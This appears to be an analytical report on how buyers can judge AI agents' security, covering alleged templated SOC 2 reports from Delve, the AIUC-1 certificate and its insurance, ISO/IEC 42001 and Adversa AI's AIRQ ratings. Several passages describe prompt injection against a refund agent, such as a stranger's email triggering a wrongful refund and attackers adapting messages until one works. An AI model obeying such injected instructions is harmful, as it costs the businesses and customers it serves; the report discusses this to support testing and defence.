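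On 6 April, Villpress noted that no independent public investigation had fully verified the claims. The auditors' working papers could settle much of the argument, but Delve's replies don't include any. An auditor who tested a control should have a record of the sample, the dates and the evidence, and a regulator or court could compare those records with the published results.

### How strong the evidence is

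The leak contained 575 files. According to DeepDelver, 81 were ISO 27001 forms and 494 were SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. DeepDelver searched the files for three odd sentences from the system description, including one about an "Endpoint Security Solution", and found each in 492 or 493 files. Almost all the reports therefore shared some text, but DeepDelver did not measure how much, so the search does not establish the best-known claim in the case, that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical.

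The description is supposed to be true of the company that signs it. Delve's defence is partly right, because the description is the company's own section and a shared template is harmless if each customer corrects it. But DeepDelver's employer had no such endpoint software and had only taken screenshots of laptop settings. It also seems unlikely that nearly every other customer, many of them small start-ups, had the same software and remote-access arrangements.

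The one exception is more damaging to Delve than the 493 matches. Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, had replaced the standard description with a detailed one of its own, but DeepDelver says the tests and results in its report were still the same as in the others. The auditor is responsible for the tests and results, which should have changed with the system the auditor examined.

DeepDelver found that some leaked draft reports already contained the auditor's opinion, test procedures and test results while the parts the customer had to supply were still blank. Delve marked these few parts of each draft in yellow: a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and a chart of key staff. The drafts also showed signs of automatic generation. When someone had typed "sdf" into the spreadsheet as a test value, the letters appeared in the corresponding report. One draft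 had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion.

Delve itself describes a similar order, in which auditors look at the evidence in a dashboard, provide a draft for the customer to edit, and "next" independently test the controls and issue the final report. A draft could reasonably list the tests an auditor plans to perform, but it is much harder to explain why it would already contain the results. They might be placeholders that the auditor corrects later, as Delve's staff apparently told one customer when they called the draft a starting point.

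One can check that explanation by comparing drafts with final reports. DeepDelver did this for the payments company Ziina and found that the only change was the addition of the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver says the same of the other companies in the spreadsheet, but shows the comparison for only a few. An auditor who tested one well-run company might honestly leave its draft unchanged, but it is difficult to believe that this happened for dozens of young companies in a row.

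The author's account of one employer supports the same conclusion. The company's report recorded that the auditor had examined a sample of new contractors, but the company had no contractors. It also recorded that the auditor had seen evidence of independent board members, although the founders were the whole board. If this account is accurate, nobody carried out those tests as described. The author is anonymous, so readers have to take the facts about the company on trust, though an investigator could easily confirm them.

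The AI company Lovable, also a Delve customer, used a different auditor, Prescient Assurance. DeepDelver concedes that the tests and conclusions in Lovable's report seem specific to the company. However, the report's system description still came from Delve's template, and Prescient never tested some of the measures in it because they were missing from the list of controls.

In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor stated that the response to security incidents could not be tested because none had been reported. Most of the reports covered about three months. If each company had an independent 5 per cent chance of an incident during its period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 1.7 in a million.

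The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as a few variations show.

| Companies | Chance of an incident for each | Chance that none had one |
|---|---|---|
| 259 | 5% in the period | 1.7 in a million |
| 150 | 5% in the period | 1 in 2,200 |
| 259 | 1% in the period | 7.4% |
| 259 | 5% a year, with three-month periods | 3.6% |

The leak's 259 files include test drafts and duplicates, so the number of companies is uncertain. The definition of "incident" matters even more. A rate of 5 per cent in three months is probably too low if a stolen laptop or a clicked phishing link counts, but it may be far too high for start-ups with a handful of employees if only a serious breach does. A company with no monitoring might also report nothing because it noticed nothing. Incidents at different companies are probably not independent either, since many of these companies used the same few cloud providers.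 If incidents tend to happen at several companies at once, the chance that no company had one is higher.

DeepDelver does not rule out that every company avoided a breach. The figure of 1.7 in a million is the chance of seeing no incidents if every line is a true record of what happened at a separate company, not the probability that the reports are honest. In a draft, the line may be a default that nobody has corrected yet, in which case it provides no evidence about incidents.

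All 259 reports also listed no customer departures during the period and no significant changes among key personnel. Even if each company had a 90 per cent chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance of all 259 doing so would be about 1.4 in a trillion. This is a better argument than the one about incidents because young companies often lose customers and staff, so the calculation needs much less guesswork.

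All 259 reports contained the phrase "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. They also all listed a control about holding cyber insurance as untestable because there had been no cyber incidents, although an auditor can check an insurance policy whether or not an incident has occurred. This is very strong evidence that somebody copied the results and that nobody read them closely before they reached the customer. It does not prove that no auditor ever looked at a customer's evidence.

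### LiteLLM and the breach at Mercor

A company can also have good security and a worthless report. Within days of the accusation, Delve customer Scape stated in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". So it would be useful to know whether Delve's customers suffered more breaches than other companies.

The breach that commentators most often connect with Delve involves LiteLLM, an open-source tool that programs use to call AI models from many suppliers. Strike Graph's *The Mercor Breach Exposed Silicon Valley's Fragile AI Supply Chain* states that Delve had "certified" LiteLLM's security compliance. Delve does not issue reports, so this presumably means LiteLLM obtained its compliance documents through Delve's platform. Strike Graph competes with Delve and so has an interest in making the connection. A copy of LiteLLM's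 report naming the auditor would be better evidence.

According to Strike Graph, the attack began in late February 2026, when a group called TeamPCP stole credentials from the maintainers of Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for vulnerabilities. A tampered version of one of Trivy's components appeared on 19 March. The group also compromised LiteLLM, and the attack spread to Mercor, an AI recruiting start-up, which disclosed a breach on 31 March. Meta paused its work with Mercor. ComplianceHub.Wiki counted five class actions against Mercor in the first week of April over the exposure of Social Security numbers, passports and recorded interviews.

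Even if LiteLLM's report came through Delve, the breach would not show that the report was false. The attackers got in through a security scanner, a tool that auditors normally like to see. A careful auditor might have asked how the company checks new versions of such tools and which passwords they can reach, but many companies with genuine reports would have struggled to answer. To learn whether Delve's reports were associated with weaker security, someone would have to compare its customers' breach rate with that of similar companies that used other auditors. Neither this one breach nor an absence of breaches at Delve's other customers would settle the question.

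### Why buyers accepted the reports

SOC 2 reports are confidential, so a company normally reads only those of its own suppliers. A sentence copied into hundreds of reports looks unremarkable to someone who reads only one of them. People could compare these reports only after a leak.

Many buyers may not even read the SOC 2 report they have. Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase, argues that buyers treat the auditor's signature as a reason not to look further. DeepDelver described a similar experience as a seller, saying that quite a few large companies never opened the report and "just tick some internal box". The people best placed to object also have little reason to. The developer pays for the report and wants it quickly, the audit firm wants more work from the platform that sends it customers, and the buyer gets a free document for its files.

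jcmunera wrote that none of the structural weaknesses described in the accusation would surprise anyone who had worked as an assessor. *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment*, an August 2026 press release from the vendor RISCPoint, compared the market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after auditing the energy company Enron. The comparison is partly advertising, but it fits in one respect. Andersen earned consulting fees from the company it audited, and a platform that prepares customers, introduces the auditor and handles the draft creates a similar conflict of interest.

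A minority of buyers noticed problems by asking for evidence, without a leaked spreadsheet or special knowledge of Delve. DeepDelver's employer lost several sales because stricter customers asked to see its penetration test report and latest risk assessment. The company had paid for a penetration test but, by its own account, received only an automated scan, and its risk assessment was Delve's default list.

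### How to check a SOC 2 report

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends much the same approach to everyone who relies on these reports. It advises buyers to ask whether the auditor designed its own tests, look for ties between the auditor and the compliance platform, and spot-check five to ten controls. The shop could combine this advice with two checks that require only the report.

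| Check | What it would have revealed, if DeepDelver is right | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the audit firm's licence and match the number to the cover | One firm's name with another firm's number | A licensed firm that signs without testing |
| Compare the categories claimed with those tested | Managers claimed all five categories, but the tests covered only security | Invented tests of security |
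| Read each result against its control | An insurance control left untested for lack of cyberattacks | A template with better proofreading |
| Request the evidence for five to ten controls | No penetration test and no real board meetings | Forged evidence |
| Ask the auditor who wrote the tests and chose the samples | Results that existed before the auditor saw any evidence | A dishonest answer |

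A reader without accountancy training could do the second and third checks in perhaps an hour. According to DeepDelver, the mismatch between categories appeared in every Type II report that Delve's usual audit firm signed. A licence check is quicker but weaker, because the alleged problem was mostly that a real firm signed what it received. Similarly, the engagement letters that Delve now offers can show that a company hired an auditor, but not that the auditor tested anything.

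Requests for evidence are the hardest to evade if the buyer chooses which controls to check. The shop might ask the refund agent's developer for the record of its last backup restoration, the date a former employee's account was closed and the full penetration test report. A developer who did the work can send these in a day. The request also protects honest developers from their own suppliers, since IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable.

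For an AI agent, the shop has to do more than confirm that the report is genuine. It should check whether the system description includes the refund agent, whether the auditor's tests covered the refund cap, and which model supplier the report leaves out. It also needs to ask the developer for the results of test attacks on the version now in use, which a SOC 2 report does not include.

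## AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents tied to insurance

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. To earn the certificate, a developer must have outsiders attack its agent, which SOC 2 does not require. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, writes the standard, runs the attacks and issues the certificates. It also arranges insurance that covers some of the losses certified agents cause.

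AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that it had raised $40 million by September 2026. The AICPA, which sets the SOC 2 criteria, has partnered with AIUC on a joint certification, Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The certification combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), so a buyer who now receives a SOC 2 report may soon receive both.

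### The requirements

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The edition of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC included this edition in the *Response to Consultation* it submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
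| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test the agent with prompt injection and similar attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers and answers outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using its tools in unauthorised ways |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs and write a plan for security breaches |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks |

One example in AIUC's submission, an agent attempting an unauthorised refund, is very close to the case of the online shop's support agent. The developer would have to show how it restricts the agent to approved tools, what transaction limits it sets, and what records it keeps of each tool call. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. This fits the shop's problem better than anything in SOC 2 because it covers both the refund cap and an attempt to get round it.

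Two certified agents can have quite different controls. Limebear counts 130 controls under the 51 requirements, half of them mandatory, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article for the certified company ElevenLabs. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional in AIUC's refund example, as is human review of high-risk outputs under AIUC-1. A shop that wants a person to approve every refund above 200 euros therefore has to ask whether the developer chose that control, because the certificate alone doesn't show it.

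A developer can also meet some requirements with documents. Under the two requirements in the society domain, it must "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and against catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. A document may be enough for a refund agent, which has little to do with either, but it is much weaker evidence than a test.

### From scoping to renewal

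Limebear describes four stages, which usually take four to eight weeks in total. The first settles the scope and identifies gaps in the developer's safeguards and policies. The developer then fixes the gaps. In the third stage, AIUC attacks the live system, looking for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and false answers. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that does these audits, the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs as well as policies.

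According to AIUC, auditors assess the controls, but AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material, so the auditor does not make the final decision. Limebear writes that the auditor does decide whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC's account is presumably more reliable.

The certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests every quarter and a full audit every year. This improves on an annual report, but the refund agent can still change between tests. If the shop's developer switches to a cheaper model in the first week of a quarter, AIUC might not attack the new version for almost three months. Until then, the standard relies on the developer's own testing. It requires this testing for changes that need formal approval, and the developer documents which changes those are.

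In its submission to financial regulators, AIUC recommends a stricter approach, in which a bank should reassess an agent after certain changes, including a new model version, new tools and higher transaction limits. A buyer's contract with the developer could require reassessment after the same changes.

It is also unclear what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says AIUC has published no repair procedure or grace period. A shop relying on the agent's certification would want to know whether AIUC suspends the certificate and whether anyone tells the customers.

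### Auditors and certified companies

Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first to gain AIUC's approval. Sensiba (2026) announced its own full accreditation on 4 November and lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as also approved. The British certification body BSI also offers the audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

The certified companies include Intercom, which sells customer-service software, and the coding company Cursor. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced its certificate in May and claimed to be the first in audit and advisory work. ElevenLabs claimed to be the first in voice AI. The most recently certified company is apparently BlackLine, which makes accounting software and announced on 18 November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to qualify (Bramwell, 2026).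 These claims mostly show that few companies in each trade have the certificate so far.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, keeps a public registry where buyers can look up some of these companies. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) covers a sales-coaching company, and its *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) covers a large automation company. Buyers can use the registry to check that a certificate is real, but they also need to know which products the certificate covers. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* names three products, so a customer using another UiPath product would have no reason to rely on it.

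Cursor goes further. Moras writes in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that the testers attacked both the desktop and cloud versions of its agents in a "representative enterprise configuration". They left on safeguards such as Auto-review, which checks risky commands before they run, so a customer who turns Auto-review off is using an agent that AIUC did not test. Customers can at least check this in the full report, which includes the scope and detailed results and is available through Cursor's website.

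### The ElevenLabs policy

On 11 February 2026 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with insurance based on an AIUC-1 certificate. More than three million voice agents run on its platform, doing jobs such as customer support and sales. Before the company could buy the policy, its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says that the tests are modelled on documented failures of real AI systems, such as prompt injection and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

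The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks and is backed by traditional insurers, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* adds that the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

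ElevenLabs' announcement omits how many of the 5,835 tests its agents failed, the insurer's name, the policy's limit, and its exclusions. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim at its launch that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, but the limit in this policy may differ. Neely attributes to AIUC the premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, of which a $50 million policy would cover a quarter.

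The exclusions may matter more than the limit. For example, a stranger might send an email that gets the shop's agent to refund the wrong person. The agent followed the instructions in the email, so it has not hallucinated, and it may not have leaked any data. The shop would have to read the contract to find out whether a policy on the terms TBPN Digest describes would pay for this.

It is also unclear how far the tests apply to each of the three million agents. ElevenLabs tells customers that an agent built on its platform is "up to 75%" of the way to its own certificate. At least a quarter of the work therefore depends on what the customer builds, such as the agent's instructions and its connections to other systems. The Italian property website Immobiliare.it certified its own voice agent in four weeks, and Limebear says that configuring the tests took less than two hours of engineering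 time. If a company skips this step, its agent runs on a certified platform but is not itself certified.

ElevenLabs also helped write the part of the standard that deals with voice, and it is open about its role. Companies often help write standards for their own industries, and they may be the only ones with the necessary knowledge. Still, a buyer might give more weight to a certificate if the company that earned it had no part in drafting the requirements.

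Publishing everything could help attackers by showing them where an agent fails most often. AIUC-1 itself requires developers to control the release of technical details, and its suggested measures include limiting public disclosure of system configurations and performance metrics. But a confidential report to customers, like Cursor's, would let buyers see the results while keeping them from most attackers. Publishing the insurer's name and the policy limit would give attackers little help.

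### What a clean test proves

Without ElevenLabs' failure count, outsiders can't calculate how reliable its agents are. But they can work out what the best result would have meant. All the figures in this calculation are hypothetical.

Suppose a tester makes 5,000 independent attempts to get the shop's agent to issue a wrongful refund, and none succeeds. If the agent fails each attempt with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. That value is about 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than one chance in 20 of completing the test without a failure.

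A rate of 0.06 per cent would still mean 60 failures in 100,000 conversations. The true rate might be zero, but 5,000 attempts without a failure aren't enough to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails 20 times in 100,000.

| Independent attempts | Failures | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 0 | 0.72% | about 720 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.06% | 60 |
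| 5,000 | 10 | 0.34% | about 340 |
| 300,000 | 0 | 0.001% | 1 |

The first row is there because 5,835 tests in 14 categories average about 417 per category. A shop that cares mainly about unauthorised refunds should look at the number of tests in that category rather than the total. The third row is there because a pass may not mean that the agent never failed. AIUC-1 requires outside tests of tool calls but sets no maximum failure rate for them. Limebear says the process produces pass and fail rates for each category, so a buyer should ask for them.

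The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is unlikely. Mindgard points out that the "5,000+ scenarios" in AIUC's tests are not 5,000 different attack techniques, because many are variations on the same one. In an extreme case, the tester tries 100 versions of each of 50 techniques, and the agent either resists every version of a technique or falls for all of them. The 5,000 attempts are then only as informative as 50, and the bound rises to about 6 per cent of techniques.

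A determined attacker causes a more serious problem. The bound applies to future messages only if they come from the same mix as the test messages, and an attacker chooses messages because they work. Suppose one in every 100,000 possible hostile emails always gets a refund out of the agent. A tester who picks 5,000 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of missing every one that works. An attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly, and the agent will fail 100 per cent of the time. The attacker also doesn't have to search at random, and can use each reply from the agent to decide what to try next. The attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tailored to one model worked far more often than existing attacks.

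So the bound is more useful for ordinary mistakes than for attacks. If the test messages resemble those of real customers, 5,000 clean conversations are fairly good evidence that the agent rarely misreads the refund policy. For attacks, the shop would learn more from how long skilled people tried to break this particular agent and whether they could adjust their attempts as they went.

### Three questions about the certificate

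In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser asks who defines the scope, who picks the auditor, and who profits.

According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the developer decides what counts as one and which of its agents to certify, with which tools and data. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, but a definition would only partly solve this, because a developer with a cautious agent for answering questions and a riskier one for refunds could still certify only the first and put the badge on a website that advertises both. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

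The developer also picks the auditor. Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened the credibility of SOC 2. Under AIUC-1, the same pressure could lead auditors to read the documents less closely. It should have less effect on the test attacks, because AIUC runs those itself and the developer can't choose a more lenient tester.

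But the same arrangement raises a problem on the third question. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC gains when more companies pass, because each one is a customer for next year's tests and may also buy insurance. Changing how the auditors are paid would not remove this conflict, because AIUC's income would still depend on the companies it certifies.

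Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies pay agencies to rate the bonds they issue, and investors rely on the ratings. An agency that gives harsh ratings may lose the issuer's business to a rival, and this payment model contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC itself modelled the standard on SOC 2 and on the ratings of Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies.

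Like the rating agencies, AIUC is paid by the companies it assesses, but it is under less competitive pressure than they were. An issuer unhappy with one agency could get a rating that investors would accept from another, while a developer that fails AIUC-1 has no equivalent certificate to seek yet. The pressure could increase quickly if a rival offers a certificate that is easier to get.

### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

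AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself loses money if an agent it certified causes losses. In principle this is a good answer to the credit-rating comparison, because a rating agency did not have to pay investors when a bond it had rated highly defaulted. The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with Kvist and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani, presents standards, audits and insurance as parts of one system for building confidence in AI.

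But AIUC may not pay the claims itself. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies for a commission, while a licensed insurer issues them and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley, a large insurer, as one such partner. Part of AIUC's commission may also depend on how few losses the insured agents cause.

If that is right, AIUC's share of a loss could be small. Suppose a developer pays a premium of $100,000, AIUC keeps 15 per cent, and the agent causes a covered loss of $5 million. These figures are hypothetical too. The insurer would pay the $5 million, while AIUC would keep some or all of its $15,000 and might lose a bonus. AIUC would also risk losing the insurer as a partner, which could be very serious for a young company with few partners. So the founders have something to lose, but "directly" overstates their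 exposure to the loss.

The insurer has a much stronger reason to check the agents, and its willingness to cover them is probably better evidence than AIUC's own incentives. The strength of that evidence depends on the contract. An insurer that could lose $50 million on a policy with few exclusions would want to examine the tests closely, while one that could lose $500,000 on a policy with many exclusions might take the risk just to learn about a new market. Insurers also cover bad risks if the premium is high enough, so a policy shows only that two parties agreed on a price. Neely argues that an underwriter's pricing can discipline developers faster than any framework document. Pricing may well discipline the developer who pays the premium, but a relying party can't learn anything from a price it never sees.

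The founders' argument also holds only for insured agents. Mindgard describes the insurance as a separate product that a company may buy after certification. Cursor's announcement describes its certificate at length without mentioning an insurance policy. If a certified agent has no AIUC insurance, its failures can damage AIUC's reputation but can't lead to a claim. The more companies buy only the certificate, the more AIUC's position resembles that of a rating agency.

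There seems to be no public record of any claim on an AIUC policy, paid or refused. This proves little, because the first policy was less than ten months old at the start of December 2026. The agents may have caused no serious losses, or customers may have had losses that the policy excludes or that they settled privately. Credit ratings also looked reliable for years, until many bonds failed at once. AI agents could fail together too, because a single weakness in a shared platform could affect thousands of them on the same day. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board about such common dependencies, and added that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence".

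Several years of claims data would be the best test of the founders' reply. AIUC or its insurers could publish how many agents they cover, how many claims they have received and paid, and how the losses compare with the test results. If agents that did better on the tests caused smaller losses, buyers would have good reason to trust the tests.

### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

A genuine certificate can still mislead if the companies that seek it are less trustworthy than those that don't. Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard Business School, found this with website privacy seals in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011). He compared sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, with other sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked websites for problems such as unwanted software and junk email. By those ratings,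 5.4 per cent of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others.

Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe gave out its seal without checking much. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. A dubious site has more to gain, so it will apply if the seal is easy to get. On average, sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, so visitors who took it as a good sign were mistaken, though the study doesn't show that the seal made any site worse. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so it was not just a result of comparing shops with simple home pages. A stricter privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, did not show the same pattern.

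AIUC-1 is much harder to get than the TRUSTe seal was, because a developer has to let outsiders attack its product and read its code. That should put off developers who know their agents are weak, if weak agents do fail. If nearly every applicant passes after some repairs, the certificate could start to attract companies that need to reassure buyers before they can sell. AIUC could show that this isn't happening by publishing how many applicants fail or give up.

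A researcher could also repeat Edelman's comparison by attacking a group of certified agents and a similar group without certificates with the same new methods, then counting the failures in each. No one appears to have published such a study of AIUC-1. The study would have to compare agents with similar tools and permissions, because a certified agent that can send refunds may lose more money when it fails than an uncertified one that can only chat.

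### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

Buyers may also see a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to control its work. An auditor would ask whether the refund agent's developer assesses the risks of its AI, assigns people to deal with them and reviews the results. The certificate runs on a three-year cycle with yearly checks, according to Limebear.

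None of this requires anyone to attack the refund agent. Sensiba, which audits against both standards, writes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. A company could have a thoughtful risk assessment, a responsible manager and regular meetings, and still release an agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email. Conversely, a small developer might build an agent that resists attacks very well but have no reliable process for checking the next version. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to look for both certificates.

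ISO/IEC 42001 has a better system than AIUC-1 for checking certifiers. Outside bodies accredit the organisations that issue its certificates. BSI (2026) announced in March that three of these bodies, in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, had accredited it. A companion standard, described in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), sets rules for certifiers on impartiality, conflicts of interest and competence.

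AIUC accredits its own auditors and checks their work. Sensiba, for example, had only provisional accreditation until it completed a "witness audit", which is carried out under observation. But AIUC decides which auditors pass, and nobody outside the company has the same power over AIUC. AIUC could hand the accreditation of auditors to one of the bodies that already do this for ISO/IEC 42001. It would still run the attacks and issue the certificates, so an outside body would also need to check the tests, perhaps by repeating a sample of them on agents that AIUC had passed.

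## AIRQ and skill scanners, which judge agents without their developers' help

AIUC tests agents by attacking them, but only when their developers apply for its certificate, and few have so far. Outsiders can judge other agents from public information. In June 2026 the security company Adversa AI published the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), which rates 100 agents using documents and known vulnerabilities. Skill scanners are programs that inspect the add-on packages agents load. Both work without the developer's permission, so the developer can't narrow the scope or block a bad result, but neither tests the agent customers use by attacking it.

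### How AIRQ scored 100 agents

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* limits the ratings to agents with real-world users and at least two of four abilities: acting on their own, using tools, keeping a persistent memory and breaking a task into steps. Each agent also needed enough public evidence for the raters to score most of its attack surface. This requirement probably excludes most agents built by one-person developers, which are the ones buyers know least about. The raters chose agents from ten classes, including coding agents, browser agents and agents that talk to customers.

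Each agent gets three scores for its default configuration:

- **Attack surface (1 to 10)** is how easily an attacker can influence the agent. It combines ten weighted factors, such as messages from users and data from outside, with a penalty for published attacks and vulnerabilities.
- **Blast radius (1 to 10)** is how much damage a hijacked agent could do, for instance by running code or using stored passwords.
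- **Defence (0 to 15)** adds up five kinds of control, each worth up to 3 points: input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring.

The evidence for a control limits its score. A control can earn 3 points only if outsiders can check it, for example in open-source code or published research. Technical documentation from the developer is worth at most 2 points, an inference from the agent's design 1, and no evidence 0. If an independent laboratory contradicts the developer's documentation, the raters follow the documentation and note the discrepancy. This is an odd rule for a security rating, because the laboratory may have found that a documented control doesn't work.

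AI models collect the evidence, write the profiles, calculate the scores and criticise the results, while people review flagged outputs and approve the final list. Adversa AI concedes that two raters could give the same agent different scores.

### The score of a support agent that issues refunds

Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, can process refunds, so it closely resembles the online shop's agent. Adversa AI's *Intercom Fin Agent Security Risks* gives Fin 2 out of 4 each for network access, credentials and autonomous action, and 0 each for running code, reading files and deploying software. The weighted average, using the published weights, is 1 out of 4, which converts to a blast radius of 2.5 out of 10. The five defence scores are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 2, which total 9.

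The ten attack-surface factors come to between 3.2 and 3.5 out of 10, depending on whether the figures in the profile already include the penalty for known vulnerabilities. The penalty is for two incidents in which attackers planted password-stealing code in software packages that Intercom publishes for programmers, not in Fin itself. The difference doesn't affect the result, because Adversa AI raises the attack surface to 4.8 for any agent with the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

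With attack surface *A*, blast radius *B* and defence *D*, the formula is:

AIRQ score = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

For Fin, this is 2.5 × (4.8 × 9/7 + 5) / 9.8 = 2.85, which matches the published score. At a defence score of 7, the attack surface cancels out and the result equals the blast radius. For example, Adversa AI's *Claude Agent Security Risks* gives Anthropic's assistant a defence score of 7, a blast radius of 3 and an overall score of 3.

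Adversa AI labels Fin's score "Critical", yet *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) places Fin in a group it calls "the lowest-risk profile in the landscape". The two conflict because the score is meant to express how much capability a buyer can adopt when the defences match it. Blast radius multiplies everything else in the formula, so an agent that can do little damage gets a low score however safe it is. Applying the formula to hypothetical agents shows how large this effect can be.

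| Agent | Attack surface | Blast radius | Defence | Score | Published risk band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin as rated | 4.8 | 2.5 | 9 | 2.85 | Critical |
| Fin with perfect defences | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15 | 3.90 | High |
| Fin with twice the blast radius | 4.8 | 5 | 9 | 5.70 | Low |
| A powerful agent with no defences | 8 | 9 | 0 | 3.46 | High |

An undefended agent that could do far more damage than Fin would therefore get a better score and a milder label. A shop choosing a refund agent should ignore the composite score and look at the three scores that make it up.

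Even those scores may not help much in telling similar products apart. The support agents in Adversa AI's *Decagon Agent Security Risks* and *Zendesk AI Agent Security Risks* both score 4.8 for attack surface, 2.5 for blast radius and 8 for defence. Fin's scores differ only by one point for defence. If all three agents score 4.8 for attack surface because that is the minimum, the scores hide any differences the raters found in how exposed the agents are.

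### The 11 per cent and the 17 per cent

In AIRQ, 44 per cent of the agents reached the defence score of 7 that Adversa AI considers adequate. These include the 11 per cent in AIRQ's best-known result, which Help Net Security reported in *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*. Those agents also had an attack surface of at least 5, which Adversa AI treats as a sign of capability, while the other 33 per cent had a smaller one. Of all the agents, 40 per cent combined a large attack surface with weak defences, and 16 per cent scored low on both.

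The division between 11 and 33 per cent also depends heavily on where Adversa AI drew the line for a "small" attack surface. Neelou and colleagues found the lethal trifecta in 98 of the 100 agents, so all 98 have an attack surface of at least 4.8. At least 31 of the 33 well-defended agents with a "small" attack surface must therefore lie between 4.8 and 5. If the line were at 4.8, at least 42 per cent of agents would count as both capable and well defended. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that several infrastructure tools missed the top group "on a technicality", but they still present the 11 per cent as a finding about the market.

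The 98 per cent figure also calls for caution. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), a press release, describes these agents as "critically vulnerable out of the box", but the raters established that the agents have three capabilities, not that anyone can exploit them. The raters also apply the 4.8 minimum however good an agent's defences are.

The 17 per cent reported as the share of controls with independent verification is the share of defence points backed by public evidence. Neelou and colleagues define this evidence as published research, inspectable code or documented compliance. The figure does not mean that outsiders tested 17 per cent of the controls, because a compliance certificate can count even if nobody attacked the agent to award it. The share of controls with a published outside test may be lower, though some developers may have confidential test results that AIRQ could not use. Neelou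 and colleagues also go too far in saying that the other 83 per cent rest on "no public evidence", since the raters gave points for the developers' own public documentation.

Some other findings result largely from the scoring method. Neelou and colleagues report that whether an agent executes tools explains 76 per cent of the variation in blast radius. But the raters add blast-radius points for running code and reaching the network, so a strong relationship was almost guaranteed. The relationship is therefore little evidence of how much damage real attacks cause.

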